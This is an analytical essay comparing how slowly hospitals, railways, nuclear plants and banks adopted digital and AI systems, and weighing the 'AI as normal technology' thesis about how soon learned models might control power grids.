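Hospitals, railways, banks and some nuclear plants don't recover software costs through rate cases the way utilities do. If these sectors adopted software just as slowly, rate cases can't be the main reason for delay in safety-critical work, and the utility record is a better guide to critical infrastructure in general.

### Hospital records

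Hospitals began trying computerised patient records in the 1960s, but in 2008 only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic system. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which funded a $27 billion programme to encourage hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). Hospitals had to show that they used the records, for example by entering prescriptions in them, and from 2015 those that didn't faced lower Medicare payments.

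Only short-term acute care hospitals could receive the payments for adopting electronic records, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-stay hospitals were ineligible, so Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used ineligible hospitals as a comparison group in a 2017 study. They compared 2008 to 2010 with the years from 2011. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year in the earlier period and 14.2 in the later one, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The annual rise therefore increased by 7.8 points more among eligible hospitals (11.0 against 3.2), and this difference is the effect of the programme if both groups would otherwise have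 sped up equally.

That assumption is doubtful, because psychiatric hospitals need different software from general ones, and the eligible hospitals were already adopting faster. Adoption that follows an S-curve also speeds up by itself until the halfway point. But a logistic curve that is rising by 3.2 points a year at 9% adoption never rises faster than about 10 points a year. Eligible hospitals averaged 14.2 points a year over several years, so the programme probably caused much of the acceleration.

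By 2015, 84% of acute care hospitals had at least a basic system, up from 9% seven years earlier, according to federal figures. That rise implies that going from 10% to 90% takes about eight years, compared with 11 to 26 years for advanced meters.

Hospitals had no rate cases, and many competed for patients, yet most waited to adopt electronic records until the government paid. Adler-Milstein suggested that such incentives suit cases of market failure. Electronic records fit because insurers and patients receive much of the benefit when a hospital avoids a duplicate test, just as a utility's customers receive most of the benefit of a shorter outage. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* quotes her as saying that the HITECH Act "really moved the needle on for-profit hospitals", which fits a financial explanation of the earlier delay.

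### Automatic train control

Positive train control uses signals and sensors along the track to send a locomotive its speed limits and permission to proceed. If the driver exceeds a limit or proceeds without permission, onboard equipment slows or stops the train. This is closed-loop control, though it follows fixed rules and doesn't learn.

The idea of stopping trains automatically is much older than the current equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* recounts that in 1922 the government ordered 49 railroads to install automatic stopping or control devices on about 5,000 miles of track. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, first recommended a study of automatic train control in 1970, after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. But in 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's safety regulator, found that the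 costs of positive train control outweighed its direct safety benefits. Most people killed on American railways are trespassers or motorists at crossings, whom the system doesn't protect. Of 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016, 75 were passengers.

In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Within five weeks a law required positive train control, an automatic braking system, by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers, or that carry heavy freight traffic along with certain toxic materials. By 2015 most railroads expected to miss the deadline, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a report from Congress's auditors. Congress gave them until 2018, with up to two more years for those that met certain conditions. In March 2018 the system was running on 45% of freight railroads' track and 24%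 of passenger railroads' track (Insurance Journal (2018)). GAO (2020) found that almost all the railroads had received the two-year extension, and that tight schedules at several of them made problems with software and suppliers worse.

On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. Railroads finished 12 years after the law, five years after its first deadline and 50 years after the 1970 recommendation.

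The law required the railroads to adopt the system, but they still had to solve the engineering problems. One company's locomotives often run on another's track, so nearly 100 railroads needed equipment that worked together. A utility, by contrast, can replace its meters without waiting for its neighbours. The railroads also had to find radio spectrum in crowded cities. They had less help than utilities with the cost, which the regulator estimated at $14 billion. Federal grants and loans came to about $3.4 billion, or roughly a quarter, and borrowers had to repay the loans.

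The mandate got every railroad to install the required system but gave them little reason to do more. A more advanced version would have let them run more trains and save fuel, but as of 2018 no American railroad was installing it, because of its extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. Some companies could also avoid part of the work by rerouting toxic cargo, which the regulator expected to remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles from the requirement.

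### Digital safety controls in nuclear plants

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement such as pressure passes a safe limit. According to *Item A-19*, a document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), digital computers first did part of this job in the United States at Arkansas Nuclear One, where they handled two of the measurements that could trigger a shutdown. The agency had noted the trend towards digital safety equipment by 1978. About 47 years later, in January 2026, NRC (2026) announced that Limerick, in Pennsylvania, would be the first operating plant with permission to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Much of the American reactor fleet still uses analog controls.

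Common-cause failure gave engineers a serious reason for caution. A protection system usually has several separate channels, so that a fault in one can't prevent a shutdown. Suppose there are four channels, any two of which can shut down the reactor, and each fails independently once in 1,000 demands. At least three must fail together to block a shutdown, which would happen about four times in a billion demands. If all four run the same software and a hidden bug disables them all once in 100,000 demands, a blocked shutdown becomes about 2,500 times more likely. These numbers are only illustrative, but adding identical digital channels wouldn't solve the problem, because the same bug would disable them too. According to *Strategy for Safety-Related Digital I&C Qualification*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, this issue led some owners to defer upgrades.

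The Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first in the country to replace its whole protection system with digital equipment. The NRC had cleared the basic platform for American use in May 2000. In 2006 the plant's owner, Duke Energy, applied to install it, but withdrew the application because the design was unfinished. Duke applied again in January 2008, and the NRC approved the plan two years later, after 142 document submissions and four audits, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Duke then planned to install the equipment one reactor at a time, from April 2011 to October 2013 (Ray, 2011, *Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station*).

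Nuclear Engineering International mostly blames Duke and its supplier Areva for the long review, because they had departed from established guidance without giving enough information about their alternatives. The regulator also had to review changes made to the platform since 2000.

*Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, Herrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies were reluctant to go first even after the NRC streamlined its review, because they saw regulatory and financial risks in doing so. The U.S. Department of Energy awarded Limerick's owner $50 million toward a project that Constellation (2026), the current owner, prices at $167 million. Limerick sells its power in a competitive market, so its owner faced no rate case and had a strong incentive to cut costs, but the plant still kept its analog safety systems for decades.

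The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing systems within nuclear plants. By 2018, after about 20 years of work, American owners had largely finished converting systems that are not safety-related, such as turbine and feedwater controls, to digital equipment, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems*. The same companies, with the same budgets and staff, left most of the safety systems analog. The consequences of failure and the need for approval can explain that difference, but general conservatism can't. A plant can make a change without prior approval unless the change raises a new safety question or affects certain licence conditions, in which case it needs a licence amendment. Some utilities told the committee behind the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and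 Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) that they allowed six months to a year for such a review, and up to several million dollars for a major change. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff disputed these figures.

Other countries adopted digital reactor systems much earlier than the United States. By 1997 Canada had used them for 25 years, and Britain, France and Japan had put them in their newest plants, though British regulators still required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B. Most of the foreign examples were new plants, whereas American owners had to alter working ones. Part of the American delay therefore resembles the slow adoption of new boilers, which utilities could install only when they needed to build.

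### Banking

Banks, the usual example of fast adoption, are ahead partly because they started early. Card companies have used neural networks to detect fraud since the early 1990s. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms it surveyed with the Financial Conduct Authority used AI, up from 58% in 2022. At that pace, adoption takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% on the logistic measure, the same as for American meters in the grant years.

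The British figure counts any firm with a single use of AI, and the two surveys may have covered different firms. American figures are lower because they include many small businesses. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. The rate in finance had not changed significantly since December. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. Older American figures aren't comparable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function.

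Banks have adopted AI widely, but they have been much slower to let it act alone. A bank that stops more fraud keeps most of the savings, and it can usually refund a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked. Supervisors expect it to test its models, but it doesn't need a licence amendment for each one. Even so, British financial firms reported in 2024 that only 2% of their AI uses made decisions with full autonomy.

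### AI in hospitals, reactors and transport

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for a stroke in a brain scan. Its public list of these devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, most of them for radiology. Far fewer seem to be widely used. Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease. Those data are three years old and miss tools that hospitals don't bill for separately. They still suggest that authorisation wasn't the only obstacle to adoption, since the FDA had already authorised hundreds of devices by then.

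Hospitals have been faster to adopt another kind of AI, predictive models. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used them in 2023, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. The payments of the 2010s had thus let AI reach wards through a product the hospital already owned. Most of these models are used to advise staff, and many never went through FDA review. Quick adoption did not prove that the models were good, and one widely used sepsis model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

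Nuclear plants have so far used AI mostly to search documents. In late 2024 PG&E began installing a generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon that helps staff find information in the plant's large archive of technical records. This is office use, or advisory use when an engineer relies on the answer to plan maintenance. There is no public record of a learned model controlling a reactor in an American commercial plant, although the regulator had already identified AI systems as a licensing need by 1991.

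Railways also use AI mainly to advise people. Norfolk Southern, a large American freight railroad, began installing trackside portals in 2023 that photograph passing trains and use AI to flag possible defects for staff to check. In air traffic control, the British service NATS and its research partners have trained AI agents to direct aircraft in a digital copy of real airspace, where a mistake harms nobody. Transport also lags in broader surveys of AI use. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* puts AI use at about 20% in health care and below 10% in transportation, but transportation includes many small haulage firms, so the figure is weak evidence about railway control rooms.

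### What predicts speed

| Sector and technology | Who pays | Who approves | Competitors? | Can a failure be undone? | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities: advanced meters | Customers, with some federal grants | State regulator, for investor-owned companies | Rarely | Usually | 10 years from 5% to 52% of meters |
| Hospitals: electronic records | Hospitals, with federal payments from 2011 | Nobody, though payments required certified software | Often | Not if a patient is harmed | Four decades to reach 9%, then 7 years to reach 84% |
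| Railways: positive train control | Railroads, with federal grants and loans | Federal Railroad Administration | Some, including trucks | Not after a crash | 50 years from first recommendation, 12 from the law |
| Nuclear plants: digital safety systems | Owners, with federal help at Limerick | NRC | Some plants | Not after a serious accident | 47 years, and much of the fleet is still analog |
| Banks: AI of any kind | Banks | Nobody for most individual tools | Yes | Often | From 58% to 75% of UK firms in 2 years |
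| Hospitals: AI medical devices | Hospitals, sometimes insurers | FDA | Often | Not if a patient is harmed | Over 1,200 authorised by 2025, but only two uses with over 10,000 claims by mid-2023 |

The fastest progress in every slow sector followed outside funding or a legal requirement. Hospitals and utilities sped up when the government shared the cost, and railroads did when the law required it. In each case the technology had existed for years, so its quality alone doesn't explain the timing. Banks needed neither because they kept the benefit of their own spending.

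Competition does not reliably speed up adoption. Hospitals compete for patients, freight railroads compete with trucks, and the Limerick power plant competes with other plants, but all of them were slow to adopt new technology. Competition seems to help only when the company that adopts a technology also gains from it, as banks do when they catch fraud.

The need for approval and the difficulty of undoing a failure usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The nuclear evidence shows only that the two together can delay one system by decades while other equipment in the same plant changes. Hospital record systems suggest that long delays can occur without an approval requirement, since hospitals could install these systems without a regulator's authorisation.

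Research on AI regulation puts more emphasis on the rules. In *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 studies, focusing on health care, finance, energy and defence. They identify three recurring problems: regulations are fragmented and lag behind the technology, the cost of compliance falls hardest on small organisations, and uniform rules fit different uses badly. They say these problems delay products and leave organisations dependent on old systems. They recommend stricter rules for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest.

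None of these problems concerns who pays for the technology, which mattered a great deal for hospitals and meters. Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma write that the problems are more pronounced in health and energy, but their tally has eight entries for finance, seven for energy and six for health care, including some repeats. Even if energy clearly had the most entries, that would show only that researchers had studied it more. Their review is good evidence that specialists agree about the obstacles, but it is weak evidence about how much delay each one causes because it doesn't measure how long adoption took in any sector.

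The comparison across sectors has a similar weakness. It covers five sectors, mostly in one country, and nuclear power overlaps with utilities because companies such as Duke are utilities that run reactors. With four possible explanations and so few cases, almost any ranking of the explanations would fit the evidence. The lags also start from different events, such as an investigator's recommendation for trains and a regulator's report on digital equipment for reactors.

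The answer may depend on which cases are compared. Airbus put digital flight controls in the A320, an airliner that entered service in 1988, even though regulators had to certify the aircraft and a failure in flight could kill everyone on board. American reactors also faced strict approval and the risk of irreversible failures, and most kept their analog safety systems for decades longer. But Airbus was designing a new aircraft for a competitive market, while the reactor owners already had plants that worked.

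## Will institutional friction keep AI out of control rooms for decades?

Utilities, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants have all taken decades to adopt some digital systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the most developed argument for slow adoption of AI, expect it to take decades too wherever errors have grave consequences. In their 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They present slow diffusion as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

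### The argument from testing

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation.

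They think safety is a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will meet, so some errors surface only in use. Their main example is a model from Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. In testing, the model could therefore use a clue that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

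A utility could make the same mistake if it trained a model to predict transformer failures from records that include repair orders. Engineers often issue those orders because they have already noticed a fault, so the model would perform very well on past data but miss failures in transformers that nobody had checked.

Developers can fix such errors through repeated practice, but this takes longer when failures are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved within hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed.

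As a rough calculation of how much this limit could matter on a grid, suppose engineers want 95% confidence that a learned controller makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 actions. If the actions are independent, the engineers need to see about 30,000 in a row without such an error, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.05. A controller that adjusts voltage every five minutes would reach that number in about 104 days. One that acts only in emergencies would need about 3,000 years at a utility with ten emergencies a year. A hundred such utilities sharing their records would still need about 30 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect privacy concerns to limit such sharing. Simulations can supply more emergencies, but only of the kinds engineers have thought to simulate.

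Regulation then enforces the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act, and they take seriously the worry that such rules will produce "runaway bureaucracy". They write that governments "can and must" regulate dangerous new uses where they appear. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading may have helped cause, after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers on trading. That example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the new rules came only after the crash, and on a power grid the event that prompts the rules could be a blackout.

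Finally, organisations change slowly even when safety isn't at stake. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will keep spreading slowly into high-consequence tasks, however fast its capabilities grow.

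But they don't expect a person to approve every action in a control room, because they think such approval usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe alternative. They prefer audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and mention nuclear reactor control as a task where narrow automated tools do the high-speed work while people keep control of the whole system. So they could consistently accept a learned model that adjusts voltage within fixed limits. Their prediction is about how long such models will take to become common.

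### Clarifications and a narrower claim

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that some readers who had become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing OpenAI release had misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

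They also argued that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Similarly, they noted that a survey found most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Surveys of utilities also count minor uses of AI as adoption.

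The guide concedes that people now get access to new technology at once, whereas they used to get it gradually as prices fell, and that this "probably made diffusion slightly faster". It also concedes, in a footnote, that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

By 2026 that second concession had become more prominent. In a July keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had presented the core thesis as true even if AI did improve itself. The new position narrows the claim, but only modestly, because Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly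 put everyone out of work. He now divides the process into four stages and expects the last, the reorganisation of work around the technology, to take decades. He says it has barely begun even among software engineers, who adopted AI early.

In May 2026, *AI as Normal Technology* separated two arguments that readers had often treated as one. It explained that slow diffusion supports its view of jobs and the economy, while its view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. It also noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

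### How well utilities fit

Narayanan and Kapoor have not applied their framework to utilities in any detail. *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays, includes applications to legal services and software engineering but none to power or water. So anyone who uses their argument to predict what will happen in control rooms has to check whether the causes it describes operate there.

Some utility cases fit the idea that institutional friction slows adoption. Utilities installed advanced meters over two decades and then left much of the data unused, much as factory owners bought electric motors long before they reorganised their factories. PJM's abandoned machine-learning projects also ended for organisational reasons, not because the models were weak.

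The record offers much less support for their claim about safety. Much of the delay with advanced meters came from finance and procurement, and nobody spent that time testing whether the meters were dangerous. Federal grants sped up installation without making the meters any safer.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list the speed limits at each stage, including the gap between capability and reliability, learning curves, safety, organisational change, laws and norms. The list leaves out finance, unless rate cases count as laws. This is a serious omission for utilities because a government can remove a financial delay with a grant or a change in accounting rules, but neither can produce evidence that a controller works in emergencies.

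In the 1990s, dozens of utilities quickly accepted neural networks, which were complex but made forecasts that could be checked the next day. This suggests that complexity slows adoption mainly where errors are hard to detect or have serious consequences. The survey of 50 applications might suggest a broader effect, but it also covered decisions about people, where an organisation may prefer a simple formula because it has to justify the decision to the person affected or to a court.

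Even the sepsis example only partly supports the conclusion. It is good evidence that internal tests can miss serious errors. But hospitals were already using the model when its failures were discovered, so the safety limit didn't slow adoption in this case.

The strongest evidence that safety concerns limit adoption comes from nuclear plants, whose owners converted their turbine controls to digital equipment but left most safety systems analog. Closed-loop control of a grid by learned models would be more like those safety systems than like a meter. Safety concerns may therefore limit the use of AI in control rooms, even though they explain little of utilities' past delay because utilities have hardly begun to attempt anything that would test that limit.

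### A projection with an invented starting point

The meter data can at least show what "decades" would mean. Assume that 1% of utilities let a learned model control grid equipment without approval of each action in 2026, and that the share then follows a logistic curve. The time until it reaches half is

years to 50% = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / k

where p₀ is the starting share and k is the speed of adoption. With p₀ at 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6. At 0.17 a year, the speed of meter adoption from 2013 to 2023, half of utilities would have such a model in about 27 years, or 2053. At 0.39, the speed in the years of federal grants, it would take about 12 years, until 2038.

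The 1% starting share is invented, because nobody has published a count. It would mean about 30 of America's more than 3,000 utilities, far more than the public record documents. The table shows how the answer changes with other starting shares, and includes the speed at which American hospitals adopted electronic records between 2008 and 2015.

| Assumed share in 2026 | Slower meter curve (0.17) | Faster meter curve (0.39) | Hospital records (0.57) |
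|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41 years | 18 years | 12 years |
| 1% | 27 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| 5% | 17 years | 8 years | 5 years |

Whether the answer is "decades" depends on which meter adoption curve the forecast uses. From any starting share, the slower curve takes 2.3 times as long as the faster one, which dates from the years of federal grants. Using the slower curve therefore means assuming, among other things, that nobody will subsidise or require the technology.

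The formula also assumes that adoption has already begun. If the true share is zero, it gives no date, because a logistic curve that starts at zero stays there. Phasor units remained rare for about two decades before utilities bought them in large numbers, and a curve fitted to that later growth doesn't show how long another product would remain rare. But learned controllers could affect most of the public well before half of utilities adopt them, because a few dozen large companies serve a big share of American customers, and large companies were often early adopters of new equipment.

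### Legal limits

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main attempt to turn Narayanan and Kapoor's safety limit into binding rules for infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The utility must assign trained people to that oversight. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

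These duties are lighter than the licensing process for a nuclear plant. For infrastructure, the supplier checks its own compliance and needs no certificate from an outside body. The Act also does not forbid closed-loop control.

The class is also narrower than it first appears. The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system for monitoring water pressure, so an AI model that only warns staff about dangerous pressure could be high-risk. A model that continuously adjusts the output of power stations might fall outside the class, because the grid can't run unless something does that job. But the Act's main text also counts a component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a regulator could still classify that model as high-risk.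 Either way, the legal category doesn't depend on whether a system advises an operator or acts alone.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the date for this class to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

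The postponement shows that the deadlines for such limits can be pushed back. It is weaker evidence that the limits themselves will be weakened, because electricity, gas and water are still on the high-risk list and a 16-month delay is short compared with any of the utility lags. American railroads got two extensions for automatic train control and still finished installing it. But the European extension delays a restriction rather than the adoption of a safety technology. Until December 2027, a utility can put a high-risk system into service without meeting the new duties, though other safety and cyber-security laws still apply. The original Act also largely exempted systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption moves with the date, systems installed during the extra 16 months could stay outside the rules until such a change.

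The postponement weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more than their recommendations. Their thesis is partly prescriptive, since they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the technology. A limit that depends on legislators lasts only as long as they are willing to keep it, and here legislators moved the deadline before the duties had applied to any utility.

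American utilities face no equivalent law. In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, which is the closest thing to a common position on the subject. The agencies ask owners and operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep people and fail-safes in place once a system is running.

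The guidance could still influence a rate case. If managers let a language model make safety decisions in 2027 and the system failed, a consumer advocate could cite the guidance as evidence that they had been warned, and argue that shareholders should pay. No commission appears to have ruled on such a case yet, so the deterrent is plausible but not established.

### The critics

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2026, disputes the claim that each application of AI needs a lot of custom engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that social media companies still needed roughly a million lines of code around their recommendation models, much of it written by hand. The critic replies that this has already proved false, because some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, wrote about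 90% of its own code.

This objection is strong for utilities because much of the cost of earlier projects came from integration, not the product. A general-purpose model that can read badly organised records and write the code to connect three outage systems could remove some of that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this objection. They accept that general models have made some applications, such as translation, almost trivial to build, but deny that this holds for tasks that are hard to simulate and where errors have serious consequences. The arithmetic about emergencies supports them. Faster coding gives a utility its controller sooner, but the utility still has to find out how the controller behaves in a rare fault. The objection is therefore a good argument against expecting slow adoption of advisory tools, but a much weaker one against expecting slow adoption of closed-loop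 control.

The same critic argues that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the wrong technologies. Search engines, social media and smartphones spread within years, and the critic considers them closer to AI than electricity or the personal computer. But consumers could adopt those products without a regulator's approval, and a failed search doesn't cause a power outage. Automatic train control and reactor protection are better comparisons for AI in a control room. The critic doesn't really contest this, accepting that diffusion is slow in safety-critical domains and writing that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion". The critic's main complaint is that slow institutions reveal little about how different AI is from earlier technology, which matters for other debates but not for predicting when substations will adopt AI.

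A harder objection is that AI can help install itself, unlike smart meters and other earlier technologies. It can try to correct the utility's network maps, draft testimony for its own rate case and write the test plan that a security auditor wants to see. If paperwork and scarce engineers caused much of the past delay, the historical record may overstate how long AI will take.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI often speeds up tasks that aren't causing the delays. Earlier software has already made much of the routine work faster, they argue, and what remains slow is held up by regulation or other outside constraints. They add that in competitive fields such as law, both sides use AI and the gains cancel out. The same could happen in a rate case. If a utility uses AI to file 5,000 pages of evidence, consumer advocates can use AI to find 500 objections, and the commissioners still have to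 rule on them.

That reply is persuasive for hearings and for emergencies that haven't happened yet. It is less persuasive for incomplete data, missing documentation and staff shortages, which held up many of the projects described earlier and could be eased by AI without any change in the law. For example, AI might shorten the preparation of a rate case by months, but Michigan's commissioners could still take up to ten months to decide it.

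## Could rising demand, competition and AI itself override the friction?

Most of the evidence that friction slows utilities comes from years when American electricity demand barely grew, before data centres pushed it up. Four pressures could now make utilities adopt AI faster: tight supply, money, government direction, and AI's ability to do some of its own installation. A utility that owns the only wires in its area won't lose customers to a faster rival, so each pressure would have to influence its managers in some other way.

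### A grid with less to spare

In its annual ten-year reliability forecast, released in January 2026, NERC projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over the decade, to 24% above the 2025 peak, and winter demand by 246 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. New data centres account for most of the increase. NERC found a high risk of insufficient reserves in parts of the Pacific Northwest and in the areas run by PJM, ERCOT and MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. Demand could outpace supply in large parts of the country as early as 2028, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *NERC Warns of 2028 Capacity Shortfalls* (2026).

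These forecasts have been unstable. In NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, expected ten-year growth rises from 55 gigawatts in the 2022 edition to 80 in 2023, 132 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. A forecast that quadruples in three years could also fall, particularly if developers ask several utilities to serve the same project. According to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*, the latest edition uses projections from mid-2025. Grid Strategies' *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* says developers are already working on many sources of new supply, though permitting and construction delays increase the risk.

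The immediate outlook has improved. NERC saw no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, which analysts called a reprieve rather than a fix (Larson (2026), *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). In its winter assessment of 18 November, NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions but finds that resources have improved (Skinner (2026), *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). Parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England could still run short if extreme weather constrains pipelines or transmission lines (Walton (2026), *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). New York's grid operator projects the state's first shortfall for 2033, at about 225 megawatts, growing to more than 1,850 three years later (Business Standard, *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges*).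 Utilities therefore seem to face a decade of tight margins rather than a single emergency.

Faster analysis is more valuable when a grid has little spare capacity. Before a utility connects a large data centre, engineers simulate what would happen if lines or power stations failed. A grid with 10,000 lines and power stations has 10,000 possible single failures but about 50 million possible pairs. At one second per simulation, the single failures would take under three hours to check and the pairs about 19 months. Engineers rule out most pairs in advance and run many simulations at once, so real studies don't take that long, but they still examine only a fraction of the possibilities. A rough study with a generous safety margin is good enough when a grid has plenty of spare capacity, but when it has little, that margin may include the capacity a new customer needs.

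So far, this has mainly led utilities to use AI in advisory roles. New York's regulators noted that National Grid has deployed the GridCARE system to help free up capacity for large customers, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. At a private meeting in late 2025, about 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, technology companies and system operators agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them. That work includes connection studies, which can take months or years (Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative's *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*).

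One case may go further. Colman (2026) reports in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* that the software company C3 AI analysed data from millions of smart meters in Con Edison's area "to adjust substation voltage". Colman doesn't say whether an operator approved the adjustments, so this could be anything from advice to closed-loop control. He says the aim was to spend less on substation maintenance, which would have been attractive even without a surge in demand.

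Scarcity also makes mistakes more harmful. If a learned controller wrongly disconnects a 1,000-megawatt power station, few customers will notice when the grid has 5,000 megawatts to spare, but some will lose power when it has only 800. So the scarcity that makes fast advice valuable also gives managers a reason to keep a person deciding whether to act on it. Operators also have ways to get through a shortage that don't need AI. As a last resort, Skinner explains, they can seek emergency authority from the U.S. Department of Energy to make data centres switch to their own backup generators. The department has also told a court that it can keep coal plants open for emergencies that aren't imminent, according to Utility Dive's *Reliability*.

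### Customers who can build elsewhere

Unlike a household, the developer of a data centre can often get a better electricity company by choosing another site before construction starts. Participants in the Stanford meeting called the availability of power a major factor in where AI investment can happen. Microgrid Knowledge reports that some large users are also installing their own generation.

A utility that loses such a customer also loses the chance to invest in serving it. If a cluster of data centres required $1 billion of new lines and substations, the utility would earn $83 million in the first year at an 8.3% return. A utility that takes three years to study a connection may lose that return to one that takes a year. This risk gives a monopoly a reason to buy AI, much as ordinary competition would, even if customers can't switch suppliers once connected.

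State governments want the investment too. Colman reports that in October 2025 a bipartisan group of governors urged congressional leaders to make regional grid operators prioritise "grid-enhancing technologies", which are equipment and software that get more power through existing lines. A governor who wants a data centre also has reason to ask the state's commission why the connection is taking so long.

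But competition for data centres mostly affects what happens before a customer connects. Once a data centre is running, its owner cares about price and reliability, and gains nothing if software switches a line without asking an operator. This competition therefore gives us good reason to expect faster adoption of planning tools, but little reason to expect closed-loop control.

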